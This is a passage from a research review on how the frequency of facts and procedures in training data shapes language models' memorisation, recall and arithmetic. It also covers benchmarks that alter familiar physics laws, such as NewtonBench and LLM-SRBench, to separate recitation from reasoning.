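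A model can recall facts whose counts fall well below these thresholds, so 2,000 mentions is not the minimum for knowing a fact. Given five worked examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Causality for that relation was only 44%.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to use a model's internal vectors to estimate how often a name appeared in its training data. For names that serve as answers, such as "trumpet", their estimates for GPT-J were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% when they used only the model's probabilities and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. The method might give rough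 frequency estimates for models with public weights and secret training data, but it would not work on a model that outsiders can reach only through a chat window.

### Controlled numbers of copies

The correlations above don't rule out the possibility that frequent facts are also simpler. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore chose at random how often a text would appear. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For half of these models, they added book passages, invented biographies and other material to the training text. They inserted most texts 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed web documents that already matched the insertions, so the counts should be nearly exact.

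One of their tests compares a text they inserted with a similar one they left out. The table gives the chance that the 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, predicted the inserted text better than the other one. A value of 0.5 means no difference.

| Copies | Passages from little-known books | Invented biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 |
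| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This rise is the clearest evidence that repetition itself causes memorisation, because the number of copies was random and the difficulty of the texts therefore cannot explain it. It takes more copies to make a model recite a text than to make it predict the text better. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted Wikipedia passages measurably better after four copies, but began to reproduce them word for word only at 16.

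The same number of copies left a weaker memory after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on a text's frequency relative to the size of the training set. By that measure, 256 copies in the larger set are equivalent to about 51 in the smaller one. A hit count doesn't account for the size of the training set, so 10,000 pages about the Nernst effect could leave a strong memory in one model and a weak one in another.

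Retention also depended on when the model saw the texts. By the end of training, the 1-billion-parameter model had not retained texts that the researchers inserted only during the first quarter. It retained more when they inserted the texts only during the last quarter than when they spread the copies throughout.

These results are hard to reconcile with the thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found, which held for the OLMo models whether they had been trained on 41 billion tokens or 2 trillion. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Many facts support a relation such as countries and their capitals, and examples of it appear throughout training, while an inserted passage is isolated. If that is the reason, a model should retain a law that belongs to a well-covered subject better than an isolated sentence that appears equally often.

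Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded biographies instead of exact copies, and the models could still answer questions about the invented people. At high repetition counts, when the prompt gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after training on rewordings than on exact copies. So 500 independent explanations of Ohm's law would probably help a model more than one explanation copied to 500 websites, although both could add 500 to the hit count.

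The comparison of popular and unpopular books is the most relevant to web frequency. The researchers took passages from books on Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, that had either more than 5,000 downloads or fewer than 100. They expected models to memorise the popular books better because other web pages discuss them more. When the researchers controlled the number of copies, the smaller model memorised both kinds equally well, and the larger model memorised the popular ones only slightly better.

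This supports Chang, Soni and colleagues' suspicion that a novel's hit count predicts memorisation partly because popular novels also have more copies in training data. Discussion of a book seems to do little to help a model recite it. But the finding applies only to word-for-word memory of short passages. Discussion of a book could still teach a model who its characters are, and discussion of Ohm's law could teach it the formula.

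### Removing and adding documents

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested facts that occur naturally in training text. They identified facts, such as the capital of France, that OLMo 2 models first got right at a particular early point in training and kept getting right afterwards. They then went back to the last version of the model saved before that point, replaced the documents that mentioned both names (here, France and Paris), and repeated that stretch of training.

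Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name suppressed learning completely, but this meant replacing 17% to 44% of the documents, compared with at most 5% for the joint mentions. In the opposite experiment, the researchers moved documents with both names to an earlier stretch of training, and the model got more of the facts right sooner. Accuracy on other facts barely changed in either case.

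Joint mentions therefore cause some of the learning but not all of it. Part of the rest may come from documents the model was trained on earlier, since the researchers changed only a short stretch of training. The model may also combine facts from separate documents.

Questions about physical laws often have no simple pair of names to search for, so for these Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the documents that shared the most distinctive words with each question. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 48.3% on questions it had just learned to answer. On MMLU, a broader exam benchmark, it fell only from 89.8% to 76.0%. The smaller drop could mean that the MMLU questions depend less on particular documents, or that the search missed the relevant ones.

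Removing a fact completely from training data is hard. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which examines how facts carry over from English to Persian, reports that deleting every sentence containing both a fact's subject and its object did not guarantee that the fact was gone. The model may have learned the connection from neighbouring sentences, as it could from a page that names Ohm's law in one sentence and gives the formula in the next. Deleting a similar amount of other text barely changed accuracy, so the loss of text alone does not explain the effect of removing facts.

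To explain a drop in performance, the same study suggests that many neutral Persian sentences about a name may have led the model to form a shallow representation of it, weakening what the model had learned from English. If this explanation is right, mentions that never state a fact could lower recall, as well as failing to add to the effective mention frequency.

Retraining is expensive, and the cheaper methods are less convincing. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated from existing models and data that joint mentions influence a model's answers. Such an estimate is reliable only if it accounts for the relevant confounders, a step that random insertion makes unnecessary.

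Other methods are meant to trace an answer back to particular documents, but repetition makes that harder. Yu and colleagues taught a model the outputs of made-up functions. A standard tracing method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when one document taught each output, but found fewer than 10% of the right documents when 50 did. Much of the failure came from the methods, which average over whole documents and, because of the factor 1 − p, give little weight to words the model already predicts confidently. Correcting both problems helped considerably.

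### Facts that a model has stored but cannot retrieve

A model might correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which band played its first gig there. Calderon and colleagues use this example to explain why a wrong answer doesn't always mean the model lacks the fact. Their storage tests give the model the original Wikipedia passage up to where the answer appears, while their recall questions leave the passage out.

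They compared facts from the most-read fifth of Wikipedia pages in their sample with facts from the least-read fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, answering without reasoning first, the results were:

| | Most-read pages | Least-read pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Multiplying the two rows shows that the model could recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. The 60% would rise by only 3 percentage points if the model had stored rare facts as reliably as popular ones, but by 20 if it had recalled the ones it had stored as reliably. Popularity affected recall more than storage in 10 of the 13 models. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma 3 models, which had failed to store many of the rare facts.

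The scoring rules probably exaggerate this difference, because a model has to pass only one of the two storage tests but all four recall questions. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test on a popular fact and an 80% chance on a rare one, with independent results. It would pass at least one of the two storage tests for 99% of popular facts and 96% of rare ones, a gap of 3 points. It would pass all four recall questions for 66% and 41%, a gap of 25 points. Real answers about one fact are not independent, so the distortion should be smaller than in this example, but the two gaps are still not directly comparable.

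Other results from the study are better evidence of retrieval failures. Models did worse on questions that reversed the order of the original text, but the gap mostly disappeared when they could choose from four options. A model that had never stored the connection should have done poorly in both formats.

Letting models reason first also helped mainly with stored facts. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and less than 20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. The questions did not require several steps of inference, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model find what it has stored. Near misses may account for some of the difference, because a fact that fails only one of the four questions is easier to recover than one that fails them all.

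If a model can recall a fact with one prompt but not another, the signal-to-noise account can't rely only on a fixed threshold for each model. Prompting with the original passage could strengthen the fact's signal or reduce the number of competing concepts. A rare fact has a weaker signal, so recalling it would depend more on such a prompt.

### Reading a wrong answer

Strong models often get questions wrong about facts they have learned, so a wrong answer about the Righi–Leduc effect doesn't show that the model never learned about it, even though the effect has a low hit count. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors on WikiProfile to failures of recall. Their questions cover relatively prominent facts, so missing knowledge is probably a more common cause of error for specialised physics.

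A researcher can investigate further by rewording the question, reversing it, letting the model reason or supplying the text that would normally precede the answer. If any of these reliably produces the right answer, the model may have stored the fact after all. With a physical law, though, the model may instead have derived the answer from the added context. Asking for a fact it can't derive, such as the year of a discovery, avoids this problem.

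If the model fails every version, it becomes much more likely that the model has not stored the fact. The fact may still have been in the training text, since the smaller model in the experiment by Wei and colleagues retained nothing from texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

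## Frequency effects in arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

A model that can multiply can work out "23 × 18 = 414" without having seen it in its training text. If a model does better with common numbers than with rare ones, it is probably relying on something other than a general method, so its correct answers are weaker evidence that it can calculate.

### Counting numbers in the Pile

Later work builds on the experiment in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (Razeghi, Logan and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested GPT-J and two smaller models, all trained on the Pile, so they could count how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the training text. They also counted how often two terms appeared within five words of each other.

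Their multiplication test had 5,000 questions of the form "What is 23 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. Before each question they gave the model up to 16 solved examples. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the second numbers and five random choices of examples. They then ranked the first numbers by their count in the Pile and calculated

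gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

For the number 23, for example, the study counted how often it occurred and averaged the model's accuracy on 23 × 1 through 23 × 50. It did the same for 24, which is more common. A model that had learned to multiply should do about equally well with both, but GPT-J's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points.

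These are GPT-J's results with 16 solved examples:

| Task | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 40.9% | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.6% | 16.4 |
| Multiplication, with "#" in place of "times" | 11.0% | 39.6 |
| Addition, with "#" in place of "plus" | 26.2% | 38.5 |
| Minutes to seconds | 58.4% | 82.7 |
| Decades to years | 100.0% | 0.0 |

In the "#" tasks, the model had to work out from the examples what the symbol meant. For the time conversions, the researchers counted how often the number appeared near the name of the unit.

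GPT-J's multiplication accuracy was 73.3 percentage points higher with the ten or so most common numbers than with the rarest, so it got at least 73.3% right with the common numbers and at most 26.7% with the rarest. Yet even the rare numbers appeared in the Pile millions of times.

### What a gap shows about calculation

The gap shows that GPT-J did not apply one reliable method to every number, but it does not show that the model had memorised the products it got right. Most mentions of 24 in ordinary text concern hours, dates and prices, and contain no information about 24 × 18. They could still help the model represent 24 well, which might make a rough method of multiplying work better with that number.

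When Razeghi and colleagues ranked the questions by how often the first number appeared near the correct answer, the gap rose from 73.3 to 82.6 points. This could be explained if the model had memorised the products, but also by the size of the numbers, because small products are both easier to calculate and more common in text.

Difficulty is a serious confounder throughout. Ni (2026) points out in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* that small integers and round numbers dominate ordinary text. Multiplying by 2 or 10 is also much easier than multiplying by 87. The comparison of 23 with 24 largely avoids this problem because the numbers are almost the same size, but it is only one pair, and 24 has more small factors. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and said that confounders might remain.

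Tokenisation is another possible cause. Tokenisers build their vocabulary from strings that often occur together, so a common number may be a single token while the next number is split into two. In Ni's illustration, 12345 is one token but 12346 is split into 123 and 46, which makes it harder for a model to learn the value of each digit. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists both tokenisation and corpus frequency as effects that comparisons of numerical answers have to control for.

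A gap of zero is also ambiguous. A perfect calculator would have no gap, but neither would a model that had memorised all 5,000 products. GPT-J's perfect score on decades and years required only adding a zero to the end of the number. A ceiling effect can also keep the gap small, because the least frequent tenth can contain at most all of the errors:

gap ≤ 10 × (100 − accuracy)

At 99% accuracy, the gap cannot exceed 10 points, even if every mistake involves a rare number.

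### How the gap grows during training

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, repeated the multiplication test on models of several sizes that had read the same text in the same order. They had saved copies of each model throughout training, and for each copy they counted only the numbers in the text it had read so far. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with four solved examples before each question:

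| Training steps | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after 65,000 steps, when a correlation with frequency appeared in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. For multiplication, the change looks more gradual. The 12-billion-parameter model's gap had already more than tripled by step 65,000 and kept growing afterwards.

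The small models had low gaps because they rarely got the answers right, whatever the number, not because they calculated more evenly. The larger models seem to have learned the common numbers first, which opened a gap that would close only if they went on to learn the rest. Recall of academic references showed the same pattern, with topic frequency making the most difference to mid-sized models.

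Because the models shared their training data and basic design, differences in data cannot explain why the gap varied with size. However, the experiment does not separate frequency from difficulty. Small and round numbers were both common and easy at every stage of training, so a model that learned easy products first would produce similar results.

The gap also depends on how many solved examples the prompt contains. At the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had a gap of 66.0 points with four examples but only 4.0 with none. Because the gap depends on both the model and the prompt, studies that use different prompts are hard to compare.

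### Which documents influence an answer

Counting how often numbers appear in training data cannot show whether a model learned from pages that contain the answer or from pages that explain the method. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) instead started with a model's answers and estimated which training documents had made them more likely.

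The study used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The models wrote out their working.

Removing each document and retraining would have been far too expensive, so the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how an answer's probability would change if training had given one document slightly more weight:

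influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, f for the log-probability of its answer, and L(x, θ) for the training error on document x. The matrix H describes how the gradient ∇ of the overall training error changes as the parameters change. A document scores highly if training on it makes the answer more probable. For models of this size, the researchers could only approximate H.

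They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question, or the top 0.01%:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found some of the missing answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, in documents outside the top 500. The models had therefore been trained on at least some of these answers but did not rely on them heavily.

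The influential documents for reasoning questions often demonstrated a method. For questions about slopes, they included textbook exercises and JavaScript code that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Documents giving the procedure, in code or mathematics, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents.

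The biggest weakness of the study by Ruis and colleagues is its sample of only about 2.5 billion tokens, which may have missed the documents that mattered most for reasoning. They consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They also did not study the later stage in which developers fine-tune a model on selected examples. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to that stage and found that difficult mathematics and easy code improved reasoning in both subjects.

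The two experiments tested different situations, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with GPT-J's multiplication gap. Ruis and colleagues chose tasks on which their models were already at least 80% accurate, and let the models write out the steps. GPT-J had to give the product immediately and usually got it wrong. Perhaps a model relies on familiar numbers only when it has not mastered a general method.

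*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It compares a model's probabilities with those of a simple statistical model built from phrase counts in the training text, and finds that the two agree more closely on knowledge tasks than on reasoning tasks. The study treats weak agreement as generalisation, but a model that guessed badly could also disagree with the phrase counts.

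### Counting a procedure instead of a name

If models learn methods from demonstrations, the number of pages that demonstrate a procedure may matter more than the number that name the concept. For example, the 4-ohm resistor problem requires dividing 12 by 4. A page that calculates speed from distance and time demonstrates the same kind of division without mentioning Ohm's law.

How much the name matters should depend on what the question supplies. If a question about the Righi–Leduc effect gives the formula and all the values, the model needs only ordinary algebra, and the rarity of the name may hardly affect its score. If the question leaves out the formula, the model must recall it first, so mentions that connect the name with the formula become important. A question can also use a very common name, such as "Ohm's law", but require a rare procedure, such as finding the resistance between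 two points on an infinite grid of resistors.

It is much harder to count how often a procedure appears in training text than how often a name does. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, note that examples of one task can take many forms in ordinary text. They therefore invented two tasks and inserted examples into the training data of OLMo models at frequencies they controlled. Both tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. One task was to compare two of them, and the other was modular addition, as on a 12-hour clock where 9 + 5 = 2.

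Each task had 10,000 examples. The models trained on half and were tested on the other half, so memorising the training examples was not enough. Larger models, with up to 4 billion parameters, learned tasks that were too rare for smaller ones to learn. At a given model size, more frequent tasks were easier to learn. Models also learned less well when the same number of examples came in widely separated batches.

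This is better causal evidence than the multiplication gap, because the researchers changed the frequency while keeping the task the same. It also shows that frequency still matters when a model learns a general method. The relevant frequency is how often the method appears, and a model may need many examples before it can handle new ones. However, the tasks were very simple, and the models were small by 2026 standards.

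*Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning models often gained little from documents retrieved when they were answering. In another test, with specially written material, guidance on how to proceed helped them more than facts did. These results suggest that missing facts were often not the models' main problem, though they do not establish what the models learned in training.

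### Models that reason at length or run code

GPT-J dates from 2021 and the Pythia models from 2023, so their gaps should not serve as estimates for current systems. Developers now train many models to work through a problem at length before answering. The closest test of frequency effects in such a model is *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which studied o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

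One study compared models' performance on common tasks and rare variants of them. Forming an acronym from the first letters of words is common, while using the second letters is rare. A model that follows the familiar routine on a rare variant gets a wrong answer, just as it would if it applied the usual form of a law that the question had altered. Earlier models did much worse on at least some of the rare variants, but o1 scored 100% on the common acronym task and 99.9% on the rare one.

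Reasoning greatly reduced the effect of frequency but did not remove it, and the difference returned on harder versions of the tasks. o1 sorted words that all began with "i" more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens on the rare acronym task than on the common one, although its accuracy was almost the same. When o1 decoded a simple cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

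Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps may not remove the effect of frequency. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, gave the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 calculations in common and rare forms. With written steps, accuracy fell from 89.8% on the common forms to 39.3% on the rare ones. With direct answers, it fell from 33.3% to 11.3%. The researchers conclude that written steps widen the gap. They do in percentage points, but the proportional loss of accuracy was smaller with steps (56%) than without them (66%). The rare forms were also harder because they used longer numbers, decimals or base 2, so the experiment cannot separate difficulty from frequency.

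Ni's tests of more recent models varied the length of numbers. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 scored 92.5% on numbers of ordinary length and 63.4% on longer ones. With extensive reasoning, it scored 86.4% and 85.0%, using about 21 times as many tokens per question. The gap shrank from 29.1 points to 1.4, partly because the model did worse on numbers of ordinary length. Length differs from frequency, but most long numbers are rare enough that a model can seldom have seen the particular calculation, so its success must come largely from applying a method.

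Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, may also weaken the link between a procedure's frequency and accuracy. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), small models were first trained on multiplication problems, only a minority of which included the working. Accuracy stayed close to zero when the models gave their most probable answers, but it rose quickly under reinforcement learning if the initial training had taught them something about the task. A model can therefore learn a procedure from rare demonstrations if later training builds on them.

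*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in Olmo 3 after successive stages of post-training. The working that the model wrote after reinforcement learning led to more correct answers, even when Dalton gave it to versions from earlier stages. Few of the four-digit and six-digit test problems appeared in the post-training data, but they may have appeared in the pretraining data.

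Word frequency should no longer affect the arithmetic when a model runs code. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) describes how a model can write a program and leave the calculation to a computer, which multiplies by 23 as reliably as by 24. Models already do this often. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that, on problems chosen to encourage the use of code, Claude Opus 4 ran code for 99.8% and GPT-5 for 73.7%. Frequency could still affect whether the model chooses the right formula.

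The gap has therefore probably closed for two-digit multiplication, at least when a model can reason or run code. It is unclear whether it has closed for harder problems, because researchers do not seem to have repeated the comparison by Razeghi and colleagues on a reasoning model. *Olmo 3* (2025) makes that possible by introducing reasoning models with open training data. A good test would use numbers of similar size but very different frequency, such as 2016, which is common as a year, and 2116. The model would multiply each by the same set of numbers, first answering directly, then with long reasoning, and then with code. If a gap appeared only in the direct answers, frequency would be affecting the calculation itself, and a model could overcome the effect by reasoning or running code.

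## Tests that alter a familiar formula or replace its names

A model that does well on questions about gravity might be working out the answers or reciting them. To find out which, researchers change a familiar formula, or replace the real names and numbers in a text with invented ones, while trying to keep the reasoning the same. If the score falls, the model may have been relying on familiarity. These tests don't require an estimate of how often a concept appeared in training, so they avoid the problems with hit counts. But an altered question can be harder than the original, which would also lower the score.

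### Changing the exponent in the law of gravitation

In Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two masses falls with the square of the distance r between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, give an example of an altered version:

F = G′ × m₁ × m₂ / r^1.5

The new constant G′ has different units from G, so that the result is still a force.

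Suppose a question states the altered law, says that two objects 1 metre apart attract each other with a force of 80 newtons, and asks for the force at 4 metres. The two laws give different answers:

original law: 80 / 4² = 80 / 16 = 5 newtons
altered law: 80 / 4^1.5 = 80 / 8 = 10 newtons

A model that answers 5 has probably reproduced Newton's law from memory, while an answer of 20 is more likely to be a calculation error. The wrong answers can therefore be as informative as the score.

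A model that answers 10 can apply the altered law, but it may still have recited its answer to the original question, because reciting and deriving give the same result there. Similarly, if the score doesn't fall when the questions are altered, the model can answer without relying on memorised answers, but it may still use them when they are available.

Most of the benchmarks below hide the altered law and make the model find it from measurements. From 80 newtons at 1 metre and 10 newtons at 4 metres, the exponent is

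log(80 / 10) / log(4 / 1) = 1.5

Two measurements are enough to work out the altered law only if the model starts from a formula in which force depends on a power of the distance. A model that has memorised Newton's law can start from such a formula, so memorisation helps it with the form of the altered law but can also lead it to the wrong exponent.

Other tests keep the facts but change how a question presents them. Examples include the grid puzzles in the physics benchmark PhysiCo and paraphrased MMLU questions.

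### Changing only the numbers

The mildest alteration keeps the formula and changes the values. In *ABench-Physics*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 100 physics problems and three variants of each. Accuracy averaged 69.5% on the original problems and 47.0% on the variants. The researchers concluded that the models often relied on superficial pattern matching.

The scoring undermines this conclusion, because a model got credit only if it solved every variant of a problem. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on the originals and 55% on the variants. If it had a 75% chance of solving any version, independently of the others, it would solve all three variants of only 42% of the problems (0.75³). If it always solved the same problems whatever the numbers, it would score 75%. The actual score lies between the two, so the scoring alone could explain the drop. It would be fairer to compare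 accuracy on the originals with average accuracy on single variants.

This kind of test can't detect a memorised formula either, since the usual formula still gives the right answer.

### Rewriting equations and adding new terms

In equation discovery, also called symbolic regression, a program receives data and must find a formula that fits it. A common test set is the Feynman benchmark, 120 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*.

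Shojaee, Meidani and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-SR*, suspected that language models had already memorised the Feynman equations. In their system, a language model proposes the form of an equation and leaves the constants blank. Other software fits the constants to the data, and the best equations go into later prompts as examples. The system reached low errors on the Feynman equations in fewer than 20 rounds, and the researchers interpreted this as recitation.

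They therefore wrote four new problems in physics, biology and materials science. In one, the acceleration of an oscillating object at position x with velocity v is

F sin(ωx) − αv³ − βx³ − γxv − x cos(x)

The Feynman problems were more predictable than the new ones for the open model Mixtral-8x7B, as measured by perplexity. GPT-3.5's errors also fell faster on the Feynman problems. Both results are consistent with memorisation, but the new equations are also longer and combine unusual terms, so they would probably be harder to predict even for a model that had never been trained on the Feynman equations.

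*LLM-SRBench* (2025) is a larger benchmark of 239 tasks. In 111 of them, the target is a known equation solved for a different variable, a procedure that *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes. Newton's law, for example, becomes

r = √(G × m₁ × m₂ / F)

The other 128 tasks combine known scientific terms with invented ones. The main score is symbolic accuracy, the share of tasks in which the proposed formula has the right form. A judge model replaces the numbers with placeholders and checks whether some choice of values would make the proposed formula equivalent to the correct one. The best method in 2025 reached 31%.

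Researchers disagree about how much rewriting an equation reduces its familiarity. *A-SR* (2026) uses rewritten equations because they make a model less likely to simply produce a textbook formula, while *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) excludes them because they may still contain clues from training. Excluding them seems safer for a test of memorisation, since a model can recall Newton's law and rearrange it with ordinary algebra.

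No newer result clearly replaces the 31% record, because the newer ones cover only part of the benchmark or use a different measure. On the synthetic tasks, *SpecEvo* (2026) reports symbolic accuracies of 41.66% in biology, 24.0% in materials science, 13.88% in chemistry and 11.36% in physics. These percentages match 10 of 24 tasks, 6 of 25, 5 of 36 and 5 of 44, or about 20% overall. The best result in *Learning to Design SR Solvers*, which used different models and a different judge, was 12.66%.

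The choice of judge may explain some of the variation. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge and found accuracies below 10% for the methods it compared. In its logs, the judge sometimes misread the task and changed constants in the true equation.

On the rewritten equations, *InsightSR* (2026) reports a score of 80.18%, up from a previous best of 50.45%. But this score measures how closely a formula's predictions fit the data, and a formula can fit well without being the right law. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) suggests that a search that rewards low error may return such a formula when the exact one is hard to find. *AutoSR* (2026) recovered the exact form of all six rewritten equations it was tested on, but six selected tasks are too few to estimate a score for all 111.

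### Altered laws in NewtonBench

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) created the 108 altered laws in *NewtonBench* by changing exponents or operators in 12 well-known laws from different areas of physics, for example turning an addition into a multiplication. The easy versions have one or two changes, and the medium and hard versions each add one or two more to the level below.

The model chooses inputs, runs simulated experiments and proposes a formula. Each law is tested in three settings, which makes 324 tasks in total. In the simplest setting, the results depend only on the altered law. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the model is given the system's other equations. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) still used the benchmark in November 2026.

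GPT-5 had the best average of the 11 models in the original study, at 72.9%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 5.3%. GPT-5's symbolic accuracy varied greatly:

| Setting | Easy laws | Medium laws | Hard laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law alone | 92.4% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Simple system | 94.4% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| Complex system | 68.8% | 47.2% | 29.9% |

A model that could only recite the original laws would score close to zero, so GPT-5 clearly did more than recite. But the 324 tasks don't include the original laws, so there is no baseline for measuring any drop in its score.

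The differences within the table are also poor evidence of memorisation. The laws become both less familiar and more complicated from left to right, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Accuracy on the hard laws falls by 53 percentage points from top to bottom, but unfamiliarity can't explain that fall because the laws stay the same. Small random errors in the measurements also lowered accuracy, by 13–15% for GPT-5-mini even at the lowest noise level.

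Across all the models, accuracy was lowest for the Bose–Einstein distribution (18.1%), which Zheng and colleagues describe as the most advanced and obscure of the 12 domains. This could be a frequency effect, but advanced laws also tend to be more complicated. Each law's hit count is the same in simple and complex settings, yet accuracy for Fourier's law of heat conduction fell from 58.1% in a simple setting to 2.3% in a complex one. For the speed of sound, it fell only from 60.4% to 45.0%.

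### Which formulas models recall without data

Huang, Liu and colleagues tested recall separately from discovery. They built 118 tasks from published research in six fields. Each task has a dataset and a formula that scientists already use. Before showing any data, they gave 14 models the names, descriptions, units and typical ranges of the quantities and asked for the standard formula. Each model answered five times per task, and the formula counted as recalled if at least three answers had the right form.

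| Models that recalled the formula | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All 14 | 11 |
| Some | 61 |
| None | 46 |

On average, a model recalled 31.7% of the 118 formulas, or about 37. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most (44.1%) and GPT-4o-mini the fewest (15.3%). The 11 formulas that every model recalled include the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, and the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the number of earthquakes to their magnitude.

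To check the method, the researchers asked ten OpenAI models the same kind of question about the Feynman equations. The models recalled 58.8% of the equations, compared with 28.3% of the research formulas. A judge model marked the answers and agreed with the consensus of five experts on 89% of a sample.

The audit probably measures recall imperfectly. A model might work out a simple formula from the units without remembering it, or know a formula but fail to recognise it from a list of quantities because the question doesn't name the law.

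The researchers then added new terms to the published formulas and let the models run simulated experiments to find the altered versions. For example, they changed a formula for how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake by adding a term for energy lost with distance.

| | Formulas that all 14 models recalled | Formulas that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least the published form | 92% | 61% |
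| Found the whole altered law | 12–13% | 12–13% |

Models found the familiar part more often when they could recall it, but they were no more likely to find the whole law. On the Beer–Lambert task, all 14 found the published form, but none found the full altered version.

When every model knew the formula, roughly 14% of the attempts that found the published form went on to find the whole law, compared with 20% when no model knew it. A recalled formula may have fitted well enough for the models to stop searching. Perhaps mostly the stronger models found the published form of the obscure laws, and were also better at finding the new terms. The added terms may also have differed in difficulty.

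GPT-6 and GPT-5.5 recalled almost the same share of the published formulas (33.9% and 34.7%), but GPT-6 scored 72.5% for finding the structure of the altered laws and GPT-5.5 scored 58.3%. GPT-6 also found 42% of all the altered laws in full, and 39% of those whose published formula no model could recall. Its ability to find new structure therefore seems to depend little on memory of the published formulas.

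In a companion test with real data, models beat the published formula on 36% of the tasks where no model recalled it, but on only 12% of those where all did. Recalling the formula may have made models less likely to search for a better one. Another possible explanation is that formulas become well known because they fit well, which would leave less room for improvement.

### How often agents try a named law first

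*UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) recorded the equations that nine AI agents tried as each investigated 80 simulated systems, such as two populations competing for hidden resources. Each agent ran experiments within a budget and proposed a set of equations, and standard software fitted the constants. An agent succeeded if its final equations accurately predicted the results of new experiments.

A program generated the systems at random. In 12 of the 20 domains, it discarded any system whose equations matched one of 300 named laws. A later check of nearly all 80 systems found no matches, so an agent could not succeed simply by recognising the system as a textbook law.

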